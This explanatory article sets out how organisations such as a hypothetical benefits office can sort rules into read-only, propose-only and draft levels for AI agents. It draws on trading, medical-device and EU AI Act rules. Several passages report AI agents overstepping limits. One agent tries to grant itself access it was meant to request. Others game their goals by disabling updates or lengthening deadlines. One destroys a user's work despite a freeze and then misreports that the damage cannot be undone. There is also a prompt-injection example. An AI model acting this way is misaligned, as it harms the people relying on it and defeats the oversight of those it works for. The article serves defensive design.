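# What AI systems may change: read-only laws and numbers, proposed policy changes, and drafts

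## The three levels of write access and the rules they cover

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text until it can write new text in answer to a request. Chatbots run on these models. A language model on its own produces only words, so a chatbot that gives someone the wrong tax deadline may cause that person trouble, but it does not change the deadline in the tax office's records. Developers can also connect a model to tools, other software that it can operate, such as a search function, a database or an email account. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can read and change files, records or settings as well as answer.

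An agent that can change records can also change the rules an organisation keeps among its records. Offices, banks and hospitals that use agents have to decide which of those rules, if any, an agent may change. One arrangement has three levels of access. Laws and fixed numbers are read-only. The agent may suggest changes to the organisation's own policies, but they take effect only after someone else approves them. It may write drafts freely, but they have no effect until a person adopts them.

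### Reading, proposing and writing

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority found no consensus on what counts as an agent. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes common features of agents, which plan with some independence and decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Engineers call the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model its harness. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do because their harnesses differ.

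Reading copies information from a store into the text the model is working on, without changing the store. The US Social Security Administration has a staff tool that works at this level. It searches the agency's policy documents to answer questions employees ask in ordinary language, and links to the passages it used. Brian Peltier, the agency's chief AI officer, said in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* that staff had sometimes used Google before because the agency's own search worked less well.

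Write access is the technical ability to change a stored file, record or setting. If the software will carry out a change when the agent requests it, the agent has write access, even if its instructions forbid the request. IMDA counts this ability among the factors that raise the risk of a deployment, since an agent that can only read a database can leak its contents but cannot damage them. The software company GitLab has a beta feature, *Agent tool governance*, that classifies every tool as read, write or delete. By default, the agent uses reading tools without asking, and a person must click "approve" before a writing or deleting tool runs. An administrator can also block a tool, which hides it from the agent.

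Proposing a change means writing it where it has no force. Programmers have long worked this way. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent called Copilot works on a branch, a separate copy of a project. According to GitHub in April 2026, the agent could add changes to its branch and ask for their inclusion in the main version, but a human had to approve and merge them.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies data-sharing agreements between companies, where software enforces whatever policy someone has published. Lee and Lee define a policy's author as the party whose act makes it binding, whoever wrote the words. An agent can therefore draft a policy without being its author, as long as it has no way to publish it. They concede that the agent can still influence what people approve by drafting it.

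### The rules of one benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office pays monthly support to people on low incomes. By law, people with a monthly income above $1,850 do not qualify, and claimants have 30 days to appeal against a decision. The office's own policy gives claimants 14 days to send in the documents it asks for. An AI agent answers claimants' questions, suggests improvements to the office's policies and drafts the letter that tells each claimant the office's decision.

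Real agencies may soon have something similar. Code for America (2026), a US nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is working with the AI company Anthropic on tools for caseworkers in SNAP, the American food aid programme. The tools would answer policy questions, review eligibility documents and draft plain-language messages to recipients. The invented office also lets its agent suggest changes to policy.

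The income limit and the appeal period are statutory rules. Legislation sets them, and the office that applies them cannot change them. The 14-day deadline is a controlled policy, a rule the office sets for itself and changes through a recorded approval. The director could extend it to 21 days, provided the decision goes on file. Letters, notes and summaries are working texts, which explain or apply rules but are not rules themselves, though a letter can still greatly affect the person who receives it.

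A parameter is a number inside a rule, such as a rate, limit or deadline, that an organisation stores separately with the dates on which it applies. OpenFisca, an open-source program that turns tax and benefit law into calculations, stores numbers this way. A sample file in OpenFisca's *Parameters* sets a universal income at 1,000 from 1993 and 1,500 from 2010, with a reference to the law beside the later figure. Storing the numbers separately is useful because they change far more often than the rules around them. In another OpenFisca example, a flat tax on salaries rises from 20% in 2015 to 25% in 2016 and 30% in 2017, while the formula stays the same. A rule engine, which is ordinary software that applies written rules and always gives the same answer for the same inputs, can use the figure that applied on the relevant date.

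Parameters appear across the other categories. The numbers 1,850, 30 and 14 are all parameters and look much alike on a screen, but they differ in who set the rule they belong to. Sorting rules into levels starts with that difference.

### The three levels

A read-only rule is one the AI system can consult but has no technical means to change. For example, a shop's till prints the sales tax rate on every receipt, but the cashier cannot change it. In the benefits office, the income limit and the appeal period are read-only. The agent can quote both to a claimant, but if the legislature raises the limit, a member of staff enters the new figure by a route the agent cannot use. "Read-only" describes the agent's access, so the rule itself can still change.

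The AI system can suggest changes to a propose-only policy, but they take effect only when someone else approves and applies them. Suppose the agent in the benefits office finds that many claimants miss the 14-day deadline because their employers are slow to issue payslips. It can file a proposal to extend the deadline to 21 days, with its reasons. It must keep telling claimants 14 days until a supervisor approves the proposal and the office applies it.

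The phrase "someone else" in that definition reflects the principle of separation of duties, under which whoever proposes or prepares a change does not approve it. In *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents draw on, an organisation can turn on a mode in which every new document starts as a draft and needs approval from a reviewer who did not write it. By default, new documents count as approved at once, which suits a person keeping private notes but makes little sense for an office whose rules bind thousands of people. Having an agent write the draft does not ensure separation of duties, because a caseworker who asks the agent to write up her own idea and then approves the result has in effect approved her own proposal.

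A free draft is text the AI system may write and rewrite at will, with no effect until a person adopts it. The agent in the benefits office can produce ten versions of a decision letter, and nothing happens to the claimant until a caseworker sends one. Sending matters because a letter can mislead without changing any rule. If the letter gives 20 days for an appeal when the law allows 30, a claimant who trusts it may give up on day 21.

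Software can turn write requests into drafts by default. The *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) specifies how agents connect to an organisation's systems. Under it, an agent's authorised request to change something becomes a draft for review unless the organisation has switched on automatic execution, which lasts only for a limited time.

| Text in the benefits office | Kind | Who can change it | What the AI agent may do |
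|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit of $1,850 a month | Statutory rule with a parameter | The legislature | Read and quote it |
| 30 days to appeal | Statutory rule with a parameter | The legislature | Read and quote it |
| 14 days to send documents | Controlled policy with a parameter | The office, by recorded approval | Read it and propose a change |
| Decision letter before sending | Working text | Any caseworker | Write and rewrite it |

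Dayos, an automation firm whose practice IMDA describes, draws similar lines for internal IT requests. It lets its agent resolve about 60% of them without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent finds the probable cause and writes up a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. These levels apply to tasks, whereas the benefits office's levels apply to texts. Dayos's freest level is also more permissive than a free draft, because a password reset takes effect once the user confirms it.

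In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which AI agents help run scientific computations, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before editing anything else in the user's home directory, including their own configuration files, since changing those could expand what they are allowed to do. For the same reason, the benefits office must keep its agent from editing the file that assigns each rule to a level. Otherwise, the agent could move the income limit to a looser level and then change it.

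### What can go wrong when an agent can write

Write access brings three dangers: accidental alteration, a deliberate shortcut by the system, and manipulation by text that the system reads.

An accidental alteration is a change that nobody wanted. Language models generate a revised page word by word, so an agent told to tidy the layout of the office's page on income could return it with the income limit changed to $1,580, and the page would still look fine. IMDA lists using the correct tool with a wrong input among the ordinary failures of agents, and describes how such a mistake can grow in later steps, as when an invented stock figure leads a supply system to order far too much. A wrong income limit would likewise affect every answer and decision that relied on it.

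A deliberate shortcut is a change that the system makes because it brings the assigned goal closer. The system need not have ill will or any motive beyond the task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might disable security updates because they force a restart. Engineers call this specification gaming. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes a related case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that was meant to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds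 tried to grant the access itself. In the benefits office, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue files could lengthen the 14-day deadline, which would lower the count without getting any claimant a decision sooner.

An AI agent can be manipulated through the text it reads. A model receives both its instructions and the documents it handles as text, so it may follow an order that someone has planted in a document, which security specialists call prompt injection. For example, a claimant could upload a bank statement containing an instruction to raise the income limit, written in white letters on a white page. Lee and Lee point out that even the name of a database column can carry such an instruction. A user can also manipulate an agent directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an agent has broad write access so that it can install security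 patches. A malicious insider asks it to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to.

A written prohibition is weak protection against any of these. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin analyse an incident in which an agent destroyed months of a user's work in seconds. A freeze on changes was in force, but only in words, which the model could ignore. No human had seen the exact change before it ran. The agent then reported that nobody could undo the damage, but a restore worked. The slides propose a check in code that rejects the request. Such a check is an enforcement point, meaning software outside the model that examines each attempted change and allows or refuses it.

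### Between full access and none

If an AI system had full write access, a single mistake, shortcut or planted instruction could change the income limit for every claimant before anyone in the office noticed. But if it had no access at all, staff and claimants would lose quick answers, drafted letters and suggested improvements, in a field whose rules even experienced caseworkers get wrong.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers who worked unaided got 49% right. Others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were correct. When 96% to 100% of the suggestions were correct, caseworkers scored 27 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers'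 accuracy, most of all on the easy questions, where it fell by two thirds.

The 49% probably overstates the problem on an ordinary working day, since the questions came from known problem areas and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. The effect of wrong suggestions is more worrying for an office considering write access, because people who would have answered correctly on their own adopted the chatbot's mistake. If an agent overwrote the stored income limit, every caseworker would receive the same wrong figure, and the record they would normally check it against would be wrong too.

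The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. This would keep agents out of much benefits work, because claims are full of sensitive data. An office that took the advice literally could still let an agent explain the published rules and draft standard letters, but not read claimants' files. The three levels govern only what an agent may change, so an agent that can change nothing may still read more than it should.

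## How to decide which level a rule belongs to

Five questions determine the level of most rules: who has legal authority to change the rule, whether it has one exact correct value, how much harm a wrong change would do and whether anyone could undo it, whether someone can check a change before it takes effect, and how often the rule must change. Authority comes first because the agent gets no write access to a rule that the office has no power to change, whatever the other answers are.

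### Who may change the rule

Lawyers already rank rules by who can make them. Statutes, which only the legislature can amend, are at the top. Next are regulations, which also bind the public and are made by government bodies using power the legislature gave them. Below these is guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a briefing for members of the US Congress, guidance generally does not bind the public, and agencies can issue and revoke it faster than regulations. Internal drafts are at the bottom of the ranking because they bind nobody.

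The Social Security Administration's *Current Program Rules* similarly lists the law, regulations, rulings by the agency's Commissioner, and operating instructions for employees. The rulings lack the force of a statute or regulation, but they bind every part of the agency. A caseworker there cannot set one aside, so an agent working for her should not be able to either. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to grant an agent more permissions than they hold themselves.

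For the benefits office, statutes and regulations issued by a department above it are read-only, while the office's own guidance is propose-only. If the office has the power to issue regulations itself, it may change them, but only through the procedure set by law. An agent's proposal can start that procedure but not complete it.

Section 553 of the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which the National Archives reproduces, requires a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule to publish a notice of the proposal and let the public comment. The agency then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. General statements of policy, interpretative rules, and rules about an agency's own organisation, procedure or practice are exempt from notice and comment. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its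 14-day deadline for documents would probably count as a procedural rule, and the director could extend it without consulting the public.

Section 553 also exempts matters relating to benefits from notice and comment, even where the rule binds people. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had waived that exemption since 1971 and taken comments anyway. HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) ended the waiver in March 2025, though HHS must still take comments where another law requires them. The Department of Labor followed in 2025 and the Small Business Administration in August 2026 (Tompkins, Freund and colleagues, *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice and Comment Procedures*, 2026). These decisions remove a public check, but a federal benefits regulation still belongs to the department that issued it, and a local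 office can change it no more easily than before. Because the department's internal approval may now be the only check before a new rule binds claimants, separation of duties matters more there.

Authority to change a rule is separate from the work of writing it. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a ProPublica report that the US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini model do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Ascher, who opposes the plan, points out that an agency must generally still publish its proposal, take comments, justify the final rule and defend it if someone sues. Under the authority test, Gemini's text is therefore a free draft, however much of it survives into the final version. Ascher worries that staff would merely proofread it, which is a concern about the quality of approval.

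A document's label may not show whether it is binding. US courts have had trouble telling guidance from binding rules, and in 2014 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused". The Congressional Research Service contrasts two documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. In one, the agency told its staff to recommend limits on mining projects, and a court declined to review it because state authorities could ignore it. The other, on air pollution monitoring, included standard wording that it bound nobody, but state authorities had to act on it, so the court held that it was open to review. An office sorting its own rules can also check whether people have to follow each one, whatever its label. If a staff note headed "guidance" requires caseworkers to refuse every claim without three payslips, it works as a binding rule, and the office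 should ask whether it had the power to make one.

Technical access to a rule, like its label, is a poor guide to its level. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that being able to edit a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. The benefits office's database administrator can probably overwrite the income limit but has no right to do so.

### Exact values, harm, checking and frequency

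Some values are best kept read-only even though the office has the authority to change them. The office could choose another postal address for appeals, but only one address is right on any given day, and a mistake could send a claimant's appeal to an empty building. If the agent notices that the stored address differs from the one on the office's letters, it can report the mismatch, and a member of staff can find out which is right. The agent can propose changing the 14-day deadline, however, because 10 or 21 days would also be lawful, and the choice depends on how the office weighs quick decisions against the trouble claimants have in getting documents.

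The next question is whether anyone can undo the harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes: those that have no effect, those that can be exactly restored, those that can be compensated for at a known and limited cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. For exact restoration, the paper requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the action's owner can put that state back without another person's help, and that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

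Most mistakes in a benefits office would fail the last condition. Suppose the agent could edit the 14-day deadline and accidentally set it to four days on Monday, and a supervisor restored it on Thursday. The record would look the same as before, but some claimants would have received letters on Tuesday giving them four days, and a few would have given up.

Undoing a change can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on four small text files, each with an agent's edit and a later edit to a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit every time, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. In the benefits office, if a supervisor raised the hardship payment the day after the agent's mistake and both numbers were in the same file,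 restoring Monday's copy would silently cancel the increase.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. Writing a draft for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment is irreversible. The same steps occur in a benefits claim, where the agent drafts a letter, a caseworker sends it, and the money is or isn't paid out.

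A change is safer if someone can check it before it takes effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article about AI systems that write, defend and test software, treats this as a separate criterion called verifiability. A change scores well if something other than the model that made it can check it, and highest if ordinary rule-following software can. If the agent proposes 21 days instead of 14, a rule engine can rerun last year's claims and count how many late documents would have arrived in time. The supervisor then knows what the change would do. She still has to decide whether the office should accept slower decisions in return, because such software can compare a result with a stated requirement but cannot judge whether the requirement is right.

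Some rules involve no calculation, such as the office's guidance on what counts as a good reason for sending documents late, like illness or a slow employer. Only people who know the work can judge whether a new wording is better, so the guidance should stay propose-only, with an experienced caseworker among the approvers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would be stricter if checking is weak and either a bad change could do serious harm or an attacker could influence what the model reads. In those cases, the model only informs, and a person decides and acts.

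The last thing to consider is how often the rule changes, which mostly affects how much work approvals take. Approving a new document deadline every couple of years takes almost no time. The suggested order of questions for phone calls might change every week, and a formal approval each time would be more trouble than the mistakes it prevented, since a caseworker can see a bad question and skip it. The office can let the agent rewrite that list freely, and each caseworker can adopt the new version or keep the old one. But a rule that changes often can still do harm if it is wrong. If a department updated a benefit rate every month, the rate would still be read-only for the agent, and the office would need a faster way for its staff to enter the new figure.

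### Schemes that sort by impact and reversibility

Much published advice on agents starts from the damage an action could do and leaves out the question of authority. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. The organisation writes these tiers as policies that a gateway applies before the agent can act. AWS warns that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or lets a serious decision through unchecked.

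GitLab's three modes for a tool are Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. A project's rules can be as strict as its group's rules or stricter, but never looser. Office policy relates to statute in much the same way.

Suppose the agent raises the income limit from $1,850 to $1,900 at midnight, and nobody decides a claim before morning. A caseworker can restore the old figure from the version history in seconds, and no claimant has seen the new one. The change could pass as low-risk and reversible under the AWS tiers. It could also count as restorable under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, and their suggested policy lets an agent take restorable actions first and report them afterwards. GitLab's default mode would ask the user for approval, but a caseworker who clicked "approve" would be allowing a change that neither she nor the director has the power to make.

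The authority test gives a different answer because only the legislature can raise the limit. Waghmare and Sufi anticipate this problem and write that they do not offer reversibility as a replacement for authorisation. Rating every statutory figure as high-risk would not fix an impact scheme, because AWS's remedy for high risk is a person's approval, and no one in the office has the authority to give it.

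Using authority alone would also go wrong, by allowing too much. Any caseworker may send a decision letter, so the letter would pass a test of authority, but the caseworker cannot take it back once it has reached the claimant. Impact and reversibility are better guides there. It makes sense to let authority set the outer limit and use the other tests inside it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ends up close to this. It sorts actions by five criteria: consequence, reversibility, the time available for review, verifiability, and exposure to attackers. But it lets only people decide on changes to the specification, meaning the statement of what a system is supposed to do. The machine may draft such changes.

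Other schemes sort rules by place or by agent. GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md*, which draws on more than 2,500 instruction files that developers wrote for coding agents, recommends three boundaries: "always do", "ask first" and "never do". Its sample documentation agent may always write new files in the documentation folder, must ask before major changes to existing documents, and must never modify the program's source code. These boundaries resemble the three levels, but they are written instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

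*PegasusAI Studio* describes a whole agent's autonomy on a scale of assist, approve and autopilot. *When Agents Act Unwatched* objects to a single setting because the same agent does both trivial and consequential things. The benefits office's agent quotes a statute, suggests a policy and drafts a letter in one morning, so it needs a level for each rule.

### Ten rules of the benefits office

The table applies the tests in order to ten of the office's rules. The deciding test is the one that made the rule's level clear.

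| Rule | Level | Deciding test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit of $1,850 a month | Read-only | Authority | Only the legislature can change it |
| 30 days to appeal | Read-only | Authority | Only the legislature can change it |
| Regulation on averaging irregular earnings | Read-only | Authority | A department above the office issued it |
| Postal address for appeals | Read-only | Exact value | Only one address is right on any day |
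| List that assigns each rule to a level | Read-only | Harm | A wrong entry could open other rules to the agent |
| 14 days to send documents | Propose-only | Harm | Claimants may lose payments before anyone restores the right figure |
| Guidance on good reasons for late documents | Propose-only | Checking | Only experienced staff can judge a new wording |
| Hardship payment of $300 under a cap of $500 | Cap read-only, amount propose-only | Authority | The legislature sets the cap and the office sets the amount |
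| Suggested order of questions for phone calls | Free draft | Frequency | It changes weekly, and caseworkers can ignore a bad version |
| Policy on home visits, not yet adopted | Free draft | Authority | It binds nobody until the director adopts it |

Making the list of levels read-only is the most debatable choice. If an agent could file proposals to change the list, a single careless click could loosen any rule in the office. An agent that consults the rules all day may well be the first to notice that one is at the wrong level, which is an argument for allowing proposals, but it can still tell the person responsible in an ordinary message. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also leaves changes to an agent's own limits to people.

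### Mixed rules

The sentence on hardship payments contains two rules. A statute lets the office make a one-off payment of up to $500 to a claimant in sudden difficulty, and the office has set the payment at $300. If staff filed the whole sentence as statute, the agent couldn't suggest an increase that the law allows. If they filed it as office policy, the agent could propose $600, and a hurried supervisor might approve an unlawful payment.

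The solution is to store the cap and the amount as separate parameters. The agent can read the cap and may propose any amount up to it. Software compares each proposal with the cap before a supervisor sees it, so she would see a proposal for $450 but not one for $550. The software must also run this comparison whenever the cap changes. If the legislature cut the cap to $250, the office's $300 would become unlawful on the day the cut took effect, even though nobody had changed the amount.

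Staying under the cap is not enough reason to let the agent set the amount itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a similar arrangement, an action envelope, in which a responsible person sets bounds in advance and the machine acts freely inside them. Its defining condition is that the organisation can reverse the action within a time it can tolerate. Money that has gone to people in difficulty is hard to recover, and the office would not want to try. The cap also shows only that a payment is lawful. Whoever manages the budget has to judge whether the office can afford it.

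Mixed rules are harder to spot in prose. An office might tell claimants on a guidance page that they have 30 days to appeal and should phone first if they want help. The deadline comes from a statute, while the suggestion to phone is the office's own advice. Staff can separate the two, or have the page take the number from the stored parameter, so that rewording the advice doesn't change the deadline.

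### The case against fixed levels

One objection to fixed levels is that they slow work down. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden by counting how often various policies would have stopped an agent to ask a person, using recordings of agents working on two sets of public test tasks. In 1,209 runs without an attack, a policy that separates reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 118 would have finished without a stop. A policy that asked only about high-severity actions would have asked 1,087 times. But in 29 runs where an attack had worked and the researchers could identify the harmful action, it would have stopped 9 of those actions, compared with 18 for the read-write policy.

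All the recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the requests, so the figures show how many requests a policy produces but not how people would respond to them. The trade-off is still plausible. A benefits office that sends every reworded sentence of guidance to a supervisor will build up a queue, and a supervisor with a long queue may start approving without reading.

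People also put rules at the wrong level. Sufi reviewed the draft reversibility classes that the two researchers had given to a sample of agents' tools. Of the 148 ratings from that review, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were looser. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could undo it, and benefits staff would argue over the same things.

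More categories would not necessarily help. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) explains that sorting too coarsely blocks safe actions, but sorting too finely creates a maintenance burden. Three levels are coarse enough that correcting a spelling mistake in the office's guidance takes the same approval as rewriting it.

When staff cannot agree on a level, the rule goes to the stricter one, because wrongly making the hardship amount read-only only delays a useful suggestion, while wrongly opening the cap to proposals may lead the office to make unlawful payments. Waghmare and Sufi apply the same principle to unfamiliar actions, which their software treats as irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* checks a list of forbidden actions first and a list of permitted ones second, and sends everything else to a person. If GitLab's governance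 service keeps failing, the agent gets no tools at all, but a tool with no rule at any level runs without approval. A benefits office should not copy that last setting, since a new rule that somebody forgot to list would be open to the agent from its first day.

A strict default makes the slowness worse unless someone can correct it, so each rule needs a named owner. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has an accountable owner set and record the thresholds for harm and reversibility, and calls for a record of who allowed each later increase in an agent's freedom. In the benefits office, the owner might be the head of policy. A caseworker who thinks a rule is in the wrong level then knows whom to ask, and the answer doesn't depend on who is on duty.

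Each entry also needs a review date, because the facts behind it change. The Small Business Administration's rule ending voluntary public comment took effect the day it was published, so any internal list that still promised comment on the agency's benefits rules was out of date that day. Advice about agents changes quickly too. Singapore published its framework in January 2026 and replaced it with version 1.5 in May, as MLex reported in *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). A yearly review would suit most of the benefits office's rules, with an immediate one whenever the legislature amends a law that an entry depends on.

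## Laws that already limit who may change a rule or threshold

The benefits office can draw up its own list of levels, but in some regulated fields the law already sets part of that list. US and EU trading rules don't let customers control certain limits on their own orders. US law on medical devices lets the regulator authorise some software changes in advance. The EU's AI Act attaches new duties to some changes in AI systems. Of these laws, only the AI Act regulates AI by name. The trading rules apply whether or not the software uses AI, and the medical device law covers devices in general, although the regulator has written separate guidance for those that use AI.

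### Limits on trading

Some brokers offer customers market access, which lets them send orders to a stock exchange through the broker's own connection. The orders can arrive too fast for anyone at the broker to read, so Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the broker to check them automatically before they reach the exchange. The terms are in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the Federal Register notice in which the SEC adopted the rule. The checks must keep trading within credit or capital limits that the broker has set beforehand, and must stop orders that look like mistakes or are for securities the customer may not trade.

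These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither a customer nor a trading program it runs can raise the customer's limit. The broker can still raise it, so the limit is read-only in the same sense as the income limit in the benefits office. Under a narrow exception, a broker may hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. According to SEC staff, the broker must also restrict its market access systems to authorised persons. The rule does not clearly stop a broker from letting an AI agent adjust customers' limits, though the broker would be responsible for the result.

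The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, using software to decide on or place orders. Before a firm starts using a trading algorithm, it must set limits on the price, value and number of orders, among other things. A firm that gives clients electronic access to a market must also be "solely entitled to set or modify" the limits on their orders, even if it buys the checking software from someone else.

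The regulation also requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm that leads to orders, and each substantial update of one. A designated person must review any material change to the firm's live trading systems before it is made, with a more thorough review for bigger changes. The firm must record when each material software change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of. The benefits office could adopt this record-keeping rule for its own policies almost word for word.

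Two things would have to be added to the regulation's requirements. The regulation does not define "material" or "substantial", so each firm has to decide which changes are big enough to count. It also does not expressly require the person who makes a change and the person who approves it to be different people, although the record has a separate entry for each. Firms must separate trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading, but this does not amount to a separation of duties for each change.

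The regulation exempts algorithms from its testing requirements if they only suggest investments and a person places the order by hand. The reasoning is the same as for free drafts, since a suggestion has no effect until a person acts on it.

A firm may sometimes want to send an order that its own checks have blocked. For example, a pension fund may want to sell $50 million of shares at once when the firm's maximum order value is $20 million. The firm can let the order through, but only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it. The maximum stays at $20 million for the next order.

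The benefits office also needs to distinguish an exception from a change to the rule. If a claimant was in hospital and sends her documents on day 20, a caseworker with the right authority can accept them, and the deadline for everyone else stays at 14 days. The agent could draft the request for such an exception without proposing a policy change. But the office can make an exception to the income limit only if the law provides for one.

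The regulation also requires a trading system to switch off automatically once a strategy has run a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. An office could apply the same rule to proposals. If the supervisor has refused five proposals from the agent to change the document deadline, the software could stop accepting more on that subject until the head of policy allows them. Otherwise the agent might keep filing them until a busy member of staff approved one.

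### Medical devices and changes authorised in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. If the manufacturer later changes the device's intended use, or makes a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This requirement is poorly suited to machine-learning software, which manufacturers improve by retraining it on new data, perhaps several times a year. In December 2022 Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes consistent with it need no new submission.

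The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The agency issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may take another route that satisfies the law.

A plan has three parts. Suppose a manufacturer makes software that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is getting worse, and wants to retrain it every year to reduce false alarms. The first part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, here the yearly retraining, and the improvement it expects, here fewer false alarms. The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and send it to hospitals, and it sets the pass marks before any of this happens. For example,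 each new version might have to catch at least 95% of real emergencies in test data not used in training. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. Here it would have to address the risk that software with fewer false alarms may also miss more emergencies.

With the plan authorised, the manufacturer can release every retrained version that passes. If it then discovers that the software can predict an emergency an hour ahead and wants to sell it for that purpose, it has to make a new submission, because the plan does not cover that use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that the current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too, for much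 the same reason that the benefits office keeps its list of levels read-only. Minor changes that never needed a submission stay outside the plan, and the manufacturer just documents them.

The plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, as well as changes that involve people. A device in a hospital may therefore alter itself without anyone approving that particular change. The FDA has approved the method and the pass marks, and relies on them to keep out bad versions, but the tests would miss any error that their data do not cover.

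Section 515C also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Policies can drift too. Ten extensions of two days each would turn the 14-day deadline into 34 days, which a director might never have accepted all at once. A supervisor reviewing the latest proposal should see both the version now in force and the last one the director considered in full.

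### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits, and some safety-related systems in regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider, usually the organisation that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

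Later changes are then judged against that assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. After such a modification, the system counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes the modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

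The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plan. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, changes in a system that keeps learning after its release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them in advance. The FDA approves plans as an outside body, but among the Act's listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. A provider of benefits software assesses its own work. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later. A provider whose documents cover almost every future change will rarely face a substantial modification, and for benefits software no outsider has to check beforehand whether the provider really foresaw those changes.

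The Act is least clear about thresholds. Schnurr imagines a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Its personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but different people may now get interviews. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification and asks the Commission for guidance. The same doubt would arise if a benefits office used AI to score claims for possible fraud and someone lowered the score that triggers an investigation, a change that may affect more claimants than rewriting the program.

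Changing one system can also affect others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk scores. If an update makes the first system more accurate, within the limits its provider planned for, the second may perform worse even though nobody changed it. An office that extends its document deadline should likewise check what else uses that number, such as a program that closes overdue files.

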